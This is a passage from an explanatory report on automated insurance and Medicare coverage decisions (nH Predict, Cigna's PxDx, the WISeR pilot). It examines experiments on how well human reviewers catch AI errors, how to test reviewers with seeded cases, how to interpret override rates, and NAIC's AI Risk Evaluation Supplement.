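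Reversals are also an imperfect measure of error. Lokken and Barrows both lost their appeals, so this calculation would count their denials as correct. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the patient's doctor has sent a missing record, even though the first reviewer's decision may have been sensible given the incomplete file. Or it may pay to end a dispute. The patients suing Humana allege that the company pays claims once they reach a judge, to avoid further scrutiny of nH Predict.

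Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case unappealed denials would be wrong less often than appealed ones. But many people in nursing care are too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them, even if their case is strong. An insurer could estimate how often unappealed denials are wrong by asking independent doctors to decide a random sample of those cases. With 400 cases, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points.

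Even this would not give the error rate of nH Predict, because the tool also makes forecasts for patients whose care the insurer approves. Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 6.4% of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. If 90% of those denials had been wrong, the wrong denials would have made up about 6% of all decisions.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The dispute over the insurer Cigna is about whether doctors looked at the files at all. Cigna's PxDx system compares the treatment code on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code. If the two do not form an accepted pair, the system marks the claim for denial and a doctor signs off on the denial.

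In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna documents, that the company's doctors had used this system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Doctors signed denials in batches, so the average doesn't mean they looked at each file for a second. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took about 10 seconds, which leaves no time to open any of the files.

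Cigna replied that the system checks codes for common, low-cost procedures and helps it pay doctors faster. It also said the check happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. The timing does differ from the nH Predict cases, where patients had to leave a nursing home or pay to stay, but a patient whose claim Cigna refuses may still receive a bill.

A quick signature does little harm if the codes are right and the list of accepted pairs is sound. But if a clinic enters the wrong diagnosis code, the software will reject a valid claim, and a doctor who doesn't open the file cannot notice the error. This can happen without machine learning. On 30 October 2026, patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

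### How software can influence a doctor's refusal

In July 2026, UnitedHealth's chief financial officer told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports that Cigna and Aetna also say they never use AI to deny care. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, told TechTarget that these statements are technically true but leave out how requests are routed. Software approves straightforward requests immediately and sends the others for closer review, where a clinician may refuse them.

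Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves 700 immediately and sends 300 to doctors, who refuse 60. The software has refused nobody, but only the patients it sent to a doctor could be refused. For any patient,

Chance of refusal = chance of being sent to a doctor × chance that the doctor refuses

The software determines how many requests reach doctors, and the doctors determine what share to refuse. If the insurer makes its rules for automatic approval stricter, so that doctors see 450 requests instead of 300 and still refuse a fifth, refusals rise from 60 to 90. The doctors would probably refuse a smaller share of the additional 150, since those requests previously qualified for automatic approval. But any refusals among them would result from the stricter rules, even though a doctor made each one.

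Poor data can affect both the software's decision and the doctor's review. Two patients might have the same back problem, but only one patient's clinic attaches the scan that shows it. The software approves the complete request and sends the other to a doctor. Without the scan, the doctor has no evidence that the treatment is necessary and refuses the request.

By UnitedHealth's own account, nH Predict has a similar influence on timing, because care coordinators use its forecast to help set the date of the next review. At that review, they either extend the stay or refer the case to a doctor. More reviews increase the risk of ending a stay too early. If each review carries a 5% risk of a wrong refusal, a patient who has four faces a total risk of about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Even if the doctor never sees the forecast, it can lead to a refusal by bringing the patient's case up for review sooner.

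It is unclear how much this matters in practice. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement, and Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. The insurer could measure the effect by hiding the forecast from coordinators for a random group of patients and comparing refusals in that group with refusals among other patients.

Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and reversal rates separately for requests that the software routes to clinicians and for those it does not. Her company's clients benefit when insurers deny fewer requests, but the figures would also help an insurer show that its routing is fair.

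### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, began a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, one company in each state uses AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of treatment, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

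CMS had reason to look for waste. Average spending on each skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that licensed clinicians must make every recommendation not to pay, and that states are also pressing private insurers to keep human judgement in such reviews. But the companies doing Medicare's reviews earn a share of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for. CMS says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomas worry they’ll lose* (2026). A penalty based on appeals misses wrong refusals that patients accept, so CMS would have to check a sample of unappealed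 refusals itself.

Cohere Health, which runs the pilot in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. Officials estimated that only 62% of requests in the state were approved on the first try, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. These statements can both be true because people review the requests that the software does not approve. The other 38% are not necessarily final refusals, since a doctor can resubmit a request with more documents.

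Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first results in October 2026 in a research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they compared changes in the six states with changes elsewhere, using the two years before the launch and the first six months after it. Spinal injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, services that did not need approval showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the new requirement caused the fall.

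Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the six states introduced AI and the approval requirement together. Paperwork alone may have discouraged some doctors from requesting treatment. To find out, researchers would need to compare the six states with states that required approval without using AI.

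Delays may also account for part of the fall. CMS records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that within three months the agency had asked at least four of the six companies for information or correction plans over slow responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, to submit a plan for meeting its deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

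The head of the CMS centre in charge told CBS News that the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, the CBS News report, also describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who had received a spinal injection every three months for several years. This year he needed two trips and ten hours of driving to get one, and he has not returned for a third appointment to fill in another form. The number of injections falls when the pilot prevents a wasteful one, but it also falls if patients like him give up on treatment that helps them.

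## What kinds of human review catch errors?

Human review can make decisions worse as well as better, as the invented insurer's false overrides showed. Yet insurers and the companies that review care for Medicare often answer criticism by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision.

Suppose reviewers see *W* wrong outputs and *C* correct ones. They catch a share *d* of the wrong outputs and override a share *f* of the correct ones. Review then removes *d* × *W* errors and adds *f* × *C*, so it lowers the total only if

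*d* × *W* > *f* × *C*

Earlier examples assumed that the invented insurer's model was right whenever its input data were correct, but real models also make errors on correct data. The input checks flagged 588 of the month's 10,000 applications, leaving 9,412. Suppose 200 of these get a wrong output, 100 because of input errors that the checks missed and 100 despite correct data.

If underwriters review all 9,412 files, catch 30% of the wrong outputs and override only 1% of the right ones, they remove 60 errors and add 92. They would have to catch 46% of the wrong outputs to remove as many errors as they add.

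Now suppose the insurer sends them only the 941 files whose outputs are most likely to be wrong, and these files contain 120 of the 200 errors. The underwriters spend 45 minutes on each file instead of 15, and catch 60% of the errors.

| | Review every file | Review the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 9,412 | 941 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 200 | 120 |
| Errors removed | 60 | 72 |
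| Errors added | 92 | 8 |
| Wrong decisions left in all 9,412 files | 232 | 136 |

The extra time explains only part of the improvement. About one in eight of these files has a wrong output, compared with one in 47 overall, so underwriters who caught only 30% of the errors would still remove 36 and add 8. A random tenth of the files would contain only about 20 errors, and the underwriters would again need to catch 46% of them to remove as many as they added. The insurer therefore has to choose the files well, and even then 80 errors remain in files that nobody opens.

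The condition counts all errors equally, but some cost more than others. If each caught error saves $2,000 and each false override costs $500, reviewing every file prevents $120,000 of harm and causes $46,000. Full review still loses money, because the underwriters' time costs $141,000 at the earlier rate of $15 for 15 minutes. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth prevents $144,000 of harm, causes $4,000 and costs about $42,000 in time.

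### Deciding before seeing the AI output

A business can try to help reviewers catch more errors by making them think before they accept an output. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test. In it, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

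The researchers tried three forcing designs. Participants either answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| In all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

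When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the forcing steps helped people resist it, but people with no AI still did much better. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than a simple delay.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing steps also made people reject some correct suggestions. Judging roughly from the averages, participants with a forcing step picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those without one. This difference may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing steps could add far more errors than they correct when an insurer's model is rarely wrong. Among the 9,412 files, a gain of 19 percentage points on wrong outputs would correct 38 errors, while a loss of five points on right outputs would add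 about 460.

Newer tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI set out a plan and then produced a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, others had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both.

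Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Doing both exercises may have been no better than doing one, or even worse. For example, Anna's underwriter would be asked which assumptions the recommendation to decline depends on. One is that her roof is 22 years old, which the underwriter can check.

Forcing steps do not always work, even for serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among participants who did not enjoy thinking hard.

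Staff may also dislike the designs that work. In the meal experiment, people who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when its suggestions were wrong. Participants in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues found the "what if" exercise more helpful than the assumptions question, but the question reduced overreliance more. An insurer should therefore measure how many errors each design catches as well as asking underwriters which they prefer.

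Unlike the other designs, answering first leaves a record of what the underwriter thought before seeing the score. The insurer can then tell whether the underwriter gave up a right answer or had already made the same mistake as the model. But answering first does little to catch bad data, because an underwriter who sees only the supplier's roof age will probably want to decline Anna anyway.

### Explanations that make checking easier

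An explanation can help a reviewer if it makes an error easier to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and this route went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

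The highlighted route saves little effort in a small maze, where people can find the exit by eye, but it helps more in a large one, where following the route is much easier than solving the maze. The researchers also tried written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace onto the maze themselves. They predicted that only explanations that saved people effort would reduce overreliance.

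The review *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. It also cites an experiment in which showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

Errors in the maze were unusually easy to see because every wrong route crossed a wall. But an explanation of Anna's score might read "roof age 22 years: +35 points", which correctly describes how the model reached 81 instead of 46 and doesn't look wrong. To reveal the error, the explanation would also have to show the photograph's date or Anna's own answer.

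A plausible explanation may even make people less careful. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of a car had contributed to the AI's answer.

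These explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Participants who found it more transparent tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with giving up right answers. Among participants with similar trust in the AI and similar views about its responsibility, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers, but this helpful effect was smaller than the harmful effect through trust and responsibility.

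The experiment identifies a plausible way for explanations to mislead people, but does not establish that these ones did. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how much people trusted the AI or held it responsible. They measured those attitudes after the task, and someone who had followed the AI many times might report more trust to make sense of what they had done. The direct correlation between receiving explanations and giving up right answers was only 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people.

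The AI's advice seemed to hurt participants overall. Out of 12 answers, they gave up an average of 1.0 right ones and corrected 0.6 wrong ones. An AI that is wrong half the time is much worse than anything an insurer should use, but a model's accuracy could fall that far for one group of files after a data fault.

### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

The meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Vicente and Matute (2026) note this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* and test the simpler measure of telling people that the AI makes mistakes.

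In three experiments, participants diagnosed a fictional disease from pictures of tissue by reporting which of two cell colours was more common. The task was easy, but the AI gave the wrong answer for every sample of one type, which made up 10 of the 60 cases.

| Experiment | What the researchers told participants about the AI | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
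| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | About 17% |
| | No warning | About 30% |
| 3 (243 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |
| | The same warning, but no AI to use | 4% |

The first two experiments look encouraging. In the first, people who were told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people who were told nothing about the error rate, though the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The difference between people told "20% wrong" and people told "80% correct" could be due to chance. The warning did not make participants less accurate when the AI was right.

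The third experiment repeated the general warning from the second, but this time it made almost no difference while people were using the AI. More than 80% of the participants with an AI said they had noticed mistakes, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the real 17%. Yet they still gave wrong answers in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. People without the AI almost never got those cases wrong.

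A warning may still help people avoid picking up an AI's errors. Once the AI was switched off, people who had not been warned made mistakes on 24% of the samples that the AI used to get wrong. The rate was 15% for people who had been warned and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group did clearly worse than the people who had never used the AI, but the two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other.

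Warnings cost almost nothing, so an insurer can reasonably use them, but it should not count on them to help reviewers catch more errors. If its model is very accurate, a truthful warning that 2% of outputs are wrong could even reassure underwriters. A message about the specific file, such as "the photograph is older than the roof the applicant describes", would give them something to investigate.

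### Sending the uncertain cases to people

A business can give people the cases that the AI handles worst, instead of trying to make them more careful with every file. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could look things up. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

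The researchers first calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true. They then had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements with the estimates on the screen. They used the results to work out which statements the AI should decide alone, and tested this arrangement on new participants.

| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
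| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | About 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

In the most accurate arrangement, the AI decided alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the other cases. When the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people in the first stage were right 62% of the time.

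Participants did worse than the AI when the AI was confident, mainly because they were too sure of their own information. Of the statements participants rated certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true.

Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate for the others added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded from their radiology experiment that it is usually best to give a case either to a person or to the AI, not both. The benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, so an insurer could get much of it without designing a better interface.

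In insurance, unlike in the fact-checking experiment, a false record can make a model confidently wrong, as with the old roof that passed as new. A system that refers only uncertain cases will accept that house. Insurers therefore have to choose files for review using the results of the input checks as well as the model's uncertainty.

An insurer also has to decide how much confidence in an AI answer is enough to skip human review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats this as a statistical problem and includes a case study on financial questions. It aims to release as many AI answers as possible without review while meeting the standards that a company's experts apply to their own work. The experts judge a set of answers, and their judgments determine which answers the system releases and which it sends to a person. The paper also calculates the least human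 effort needed to guarantee that the standards are met.

If experts check 300 randomly chosen automatic decisions and find no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its automatic decisions are wrong, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, the experts would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors.

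### Testing the reviewers

An insurer can test what its own underwriters catch by placing seeded cases, which have a known wrong output, in their review queues. Experiments with meals and mazes do not measure this.

To make a test file with a known error, a tester takes a closed file with verified facts, changes a fact such as the roof age, rescores the file and adds it to an underwriter's ordinary work. The test file should contain the same evidence as a live file. If the tester includes a building permit that underwriters normally never see, the catch rate will look too high. Some of the errors should favour the customer, and the software must stop the decision on a test file from reaching a real customer.

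Suppose underwriters catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The insurer that reviews every file needs a catch rate of 46% to break even, so the low end of the interval is only just good enough. If the underwriters caught 120 of 200 errors, also 60%, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

The same 50 cases are too few to assess individual underwriters. If ten underwriters get five each, one who catches three could have a true catch rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. The insurer should not discipline or reward anyone based on such a result. It should also spread the cases over several months, because underwriters who suddenly see many errors may become more alert than usual. Telling staff that the tests exist, but not which files are tests, seems fair and may encourage them to check.

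Seeded errors measure *d* but not *f*. To measure *f*, the insurer could also plant cases where the output is known to be correct, but it would need a lot of them. If underwriters override 1 of 100, the true value of *f* could be from 0.2% to 5.4%, and at 5.4% they would wrongly override nearly 500 of the insurer's 9,212 correct outputs. Checking the overrides themselves is more efficient. If underwriters review every file and make 152 overrides a month, an expert can investigate all 152 and count how many were mistakes.

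Seeded cases also reveal only the kinds of error the testers thought of. To find others, the insurer can use blind second review, in which another underwriter decides the same file without seeing the AI output or the first decision. If the two underwriters disagree, the first may have followed a bad score.

When a second person reviews decisions, most disagreements may be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 500 decisions are wrong, and second reviewers make independent mistakes on 10% of files. They will disagree with about 9 of the wrong decisions and 49 of the right ones. Somebody then has to settle the 58 disagreements with evidence, such as a call to the customer or a new photograph. If both underwriters see only the same false roof age, they will probably agree, and the error will remain hidden.

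The insurer therefore also needs to verify a random sample of decisions against fresh evidence, including automatic approvals. In the example where underwriters review the riskiest tenth, the other 8,471 files contain 80 errors. A sample of 400 would include about four on average. If the insurer finds four, it can estimate that between 33 and 215 of the 8,471 files are wrong each month. That range is wide, but without the sample the insurer would have no estimate for nine-tenths of its decisions.

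### Reading an override rate

Many businesses measure none of this and look at the override rate instead, because their software already records it. The rate mixes together the quality of the model and the behaviour of its reviewers:

Override rate = (*d* × *W* + *f* × *C*) / (*W* + *C*)

Three teams that each review 1,000 outputs can have the same rate for very different reasons.

| Team | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
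|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, attentive reviewers | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 92 |
| Good model, poor judgement | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 20 |

A manager who sees only the 1% cannot tell these teams apart. A falling rate is also hard to interpret. Developers may have improved the model, or underwriters may have more files to clear or now fear a penalty for disagreeing. The AI's confidence may also be a cause, since people in the fact-checking experiment spent less time on a statement when the AI was certain. If underwriters behave the same way, they will rarely override a confident score, even when it is based on false information.

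The override rate is more useful once the insurer has estimated the share of wrong outputs from a random sample. Reviewers cannot have caught more errors than the number of outputs they overrode. If 4% of the outputs they review are wrong and they override 1%, they caught at most 25% of the errors. An override rate of 4% would not show that they caught them all, because they may have overridden correct outputs. Regulators who ask for override rates face the same difficulty in interpreting them.

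### Should the insurer remove the reviewer?

If tests show that reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, the simplest remedy is to stop having them review the outputs. In the fact-checking experiment, people who decided every case with AI help were slightly less accurate than the AI alone, and they took an average of 47 seconds per statement in the first stage. Routine review can also delay decisions for all customers while correcting only a few.

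The argument gets stronger as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

There is also a theoretical case for automation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's prediction as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. If people make this mistake, a sufficiently accurate AI does better alone than a person does, with or without AI help. When the person and the AI rely on nearly the same facts, the AI only has to be more accurate than the person, but the less their information overlaps, the more accurate it has to be.

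An insurer cannot rely on a fixed formula, such as averaging the underwriter's probability with the model's, to solve the problem. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) calls a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party. It proves that the only reliable rules are essentially those that always follow the same party, with an exception when another party is completely certain. This holds even if everyone's probabilities are calibrated. An insurer therefore has to test its chosen rule on its own files, although the theorem does not show that combining judgements usually fails.

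The need for accountability is a good reason to have a person who answers for an automated system and has the power to change or stop it, but a weaker reason to have an underwriter approve every file. Matschak and colleagues note that the law does not recognise AI as something that can bear responsibility, and Vicente and Matute point out that European data protection law limits fully automated decisions with significant effects on people. But signing off on a file does not make anyone feel responsible, and in the car experiment, people who held the AI more responsible made more mistakes by following it.

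Unusual cases are a better reason to keep human reviewers. A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will score a house that was half rebuilt after a fire, but a person can phone the owner to ask about it. The Bayesian model also supports keeping reviewers, because in it a person who knows something the AI doesn't, and weighs it correctly, always adds something to the decision.

That advantage may shrink as AI systems gain access to more information. Participants in the fact-checking experiment said they had used outside sources for 64% of the statements, while GPT-4o could not search the internet. If an insurer lets its model request permits and new photographs, its underwriters may have less to add. The insurer would still need people to handle conflicting sources and to notice when the system stops working as it did in the tests. For example, a model that outperformed the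 underwriters may do much worse after a supplier changes a code.

Customers also need someone who can reconsider a decision. A person reviewing an appeal is better placed to find an error than one who checks every output, because the customer has pointed to a possible error and may have sent evidence that the model never received. But an appeal helps only if the reviewer can investigate and reverse the decision. Appeals also cannot replace checks of random samples, because customers rarely contest errors in their favour.

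These replies justify keeping people in the process, but not having them approve every output. Reviewing all 9,412 files for 15 minutes each takes the hypothetical insurer about 2,350 hours a month. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth, for 45 minutes each, would take about 700. The insurer could spend some of the 1,650 hours saved on verifying samples, investigating overrides and hearing appeals.

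## What do regulators ask of data checks and human review?

An insurer that stops requiring underwriters to approve every file may have to justify the change to its regulators, who usually treat human review as a safeguard. Regulators have written a good deal about what a reviewer should be able to do, but much less about checking whether the facts in an individual customer's file are correct.

### What US insurance regulators expect

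In December 2023 NAIC issued a model bulletin on how regulators apply existing insurance law to AI. Each state can adopt it as its own guidance, and twenty-four had done so by 2025, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Insurers*. NAIC holds that the law applies whether a person, an algorithm or an outside supplier makes the decision, as Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* reports. So Anna's insurer is responsible for its decision even if the wrong roof age came from someone else.

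Under the bulletin, an insurer needs a written program for its use of AI, with senior managers accountable for it and training for the staff involved. It has to investigate outside suppliers' systems and data before using them. Its contracts with suppliers should let it audit them and require them to cooperate with regulators. The bulletin also lists aspects of data that an insurer should attend to, including currency (how up to date the data are), lineage (where they came from), quality and suitability.

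Those words cover most of the input checks described earlier, but the bulletin sets no limits, such as how old an aerial photograph may be or what share of files may contain an error. Two insurers could adopt the same policy on keeping data current even if only one of them checks the dates of its photographs.

### Four sets of questions

NAIC wrote the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to help examiners find out what insurers do in practice. It is a set of optional questions, not a certification, rating or new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. The table describes version 5.0 of NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, which regulators released for comment that August.

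| Exhibit | What examiners ask for |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each part of the business, and a list of models with their effects on consumers and finances |
| B | The written AI program, including how the insurer tests suppliers' systems and tracks complaints |
| C | The purpose, limits and testing of each high-risk model, and whether it supports, augments or automates decisions |
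| D | The types of data the models use, and where each type comes from |

In Exhibit B, an insurer has to describe whether a system that directly affects consumers has a human in the loop, whether it handles a high volume of cases, how staff find and resolve errors, and whether the company cut staff when it introduced the system. An examiner can compare these answers. If the invented insurer claimed that people review all 10,000 monthly applications but employed only three underwriters, each file would get less than three minutes.

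Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, from aerial images and income to medical records and weather, with another row for anything else. For each type, the insurer describes how the model uses the data and names any outside supplier. The instructions focus on data used to train and test models, not on the facts the model receives about each customer.

Anna's insurer could truthfully tell an examiner that it buys aerial images from a named supplier and uses them to score roofs, and the examiner still would not learn that some photographs predate the roofs. Examiners can ask for a data dictionary, which defines each field. The dictionary could show that "roof age" is an estimate, but not how often the estimate is wrong.

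States can add their own questions, so an examiner could ask what share of files fail each input check, how old the photographs are, and how often a customer who disputes a fact turns out to be right. The existing questions about suppliers could still help a regulator see how many insurers depend on the same supplier, which a single insurer can't tell from its own records.

### Three tests of human review

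The working group released version 7.0 in November 2026. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), it gives examiners three things to consider when an insurer relies on a human in the loop:

- **Authority.** Can the reviewer really reverse, change or escalate a decision, and do overrides happen and leave a record?
- **Competence.** Does the reviewer have the experience and qualifications to judge how well the AI tool performs?
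- **Evidence.** Does the design of the review support effective oversight, and can the insurer show that it works through measures such as override and escalation rates?

An underwriter who fears a penalty for every override would fail the test of authority, even if the written procedure allows overrides. A company could fail the test of competence if it has replaced its experienced adjusters with beginners who have never valued a loss without software.

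The request for evidence is the biggest step forward, because an insurer can't meet it with a job description alone. But the two suggested measures, override rate and escalation rate, are weak. Attentive and inattentive reviewers can have the same override rate, and an escalation rate shows only how often reviewers pass a case to someone else. The words "such as" make these measures examples, so an insurer could offer better evidence, like its reviewers' catch rate in tests with seeded cases.

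Even an underwriter with full authority and 20 years' experience can't correct Anna's roof age if the screen shows only her score. An examiner could raise this when assessing the design of the review, but might not think to. The simplest way to check for this problem is to open a few real files and look at what the reviewer sees.

#### A case in which a person changed the result

According to the NAIC minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best said in his August presentation to the working group that a company should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. If a model drifts, he said, the company should be able to show how it responded, such as by restricting where staff use the model or sending more cases to a person. He gave little weight to a dashboard that has never led to a change. He was not announcing new rating criteria.

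A company that can't produce a single example has a serious problem, unless it handles very few cases or its model is almost never wrong. Producing one is much weaker evidence that the review works. If reviewers at the invented insurer had only a 1% chance of catching each of the 400 wrong outputs in a month, they would still have a 98% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰), so the insurer could bring a new example to nearly every monthly meeting. The example might also be a case where the reviewer wrongly overrode a correct output. An examiner would learn more by picking 20 overrides at random and asking what evidence the reviewer had for each.

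#### Did NAIC adopt it?

The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at NAIC's meeting of 14–17 November 2026. Legal 500's article, dated 18 November, still describes adoption as a plan, so the outcome is unconfirmed. Adoption would not oblige any state to use the questions, but Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* advises insurers to expect them to become the standard framework for AI inquiries, including in states outside the pilot.

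### What insurers objected to

Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups were criticising the project heavily before the pilot began. One letter from late 2025, in NAIC's collected comments on version 2.0, suggested that the questions in Exhibit D might fit better with a different working group, on privacy. Version 6.0 drew more than 20 letters from trade associations, suppliers and consultants in October 2026. The table shows how the working group dealt with some of the objections.

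| What industry wanted | Version 7.0 |
|---|---|
| Leave out models that are static and transparent | Examiners may leave them out but don't have to |
| Drop the question about testing for proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race | Dropped |
| Avoid duplicating an insurer's existing list of AI systems | The insurer can ask whether its own list is enough |
| Count a decision as adverse only if it breaks insurance rules | Refused |
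| Drop questions about AI tools that staff use without permission, and about general office assistants | Refused |

The first change is reasonable if the concern is an opaque model, since regulators already see many pricing formulas in insurers' rate filings. It helps less with input errors, because even a simple, published formula gives the wrong price if the roof age is wrong. Robodebt, for example, used a fixed calculation that anyone could have checked by hand. Version 7.0 makes clear, however, that the type of model is only one factor in deciding whether to look further.

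The working group was right to reject the narrower definition of an adverse decision. An insurer may be legally entitled to decline houses with 22-year-old roofs, so declining Anna could be lawful and still be a mistake. The broader definition will also capture ordinary premium increases and non-renewals, as trade groups fear, but those are the decisions in which input errors harm customers.

Version 7.0 also limits Exhibit D to data used in high-risk models. In version 5.0, insurers set the criteria for high-risk models, although examiners could ask how they chose them. If insurers still set the criteria, a company that rates its roof-scoring model as moderate-risk could avoid the data questions unless an examiner challenges the rating.

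Other changes make the questions more demanding. Examiners can ask whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it, which changes trigger new testing, and how an insurer learns that a supplier has changed its product. An insurer with no answer to the last question would probably learn of a changed unit or code from its customers' complaints.

Examiners will pair many questions with requests for documents instead of relying on managers' descriptions. But the working group declined to adopt the formal standards of evidence that several commenters proposed, and refers examiners to NAIC's existing handbooks. Examiners will therefore differ in how much proof they require that an insurer's review catches errors.

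### Laws on medical denials

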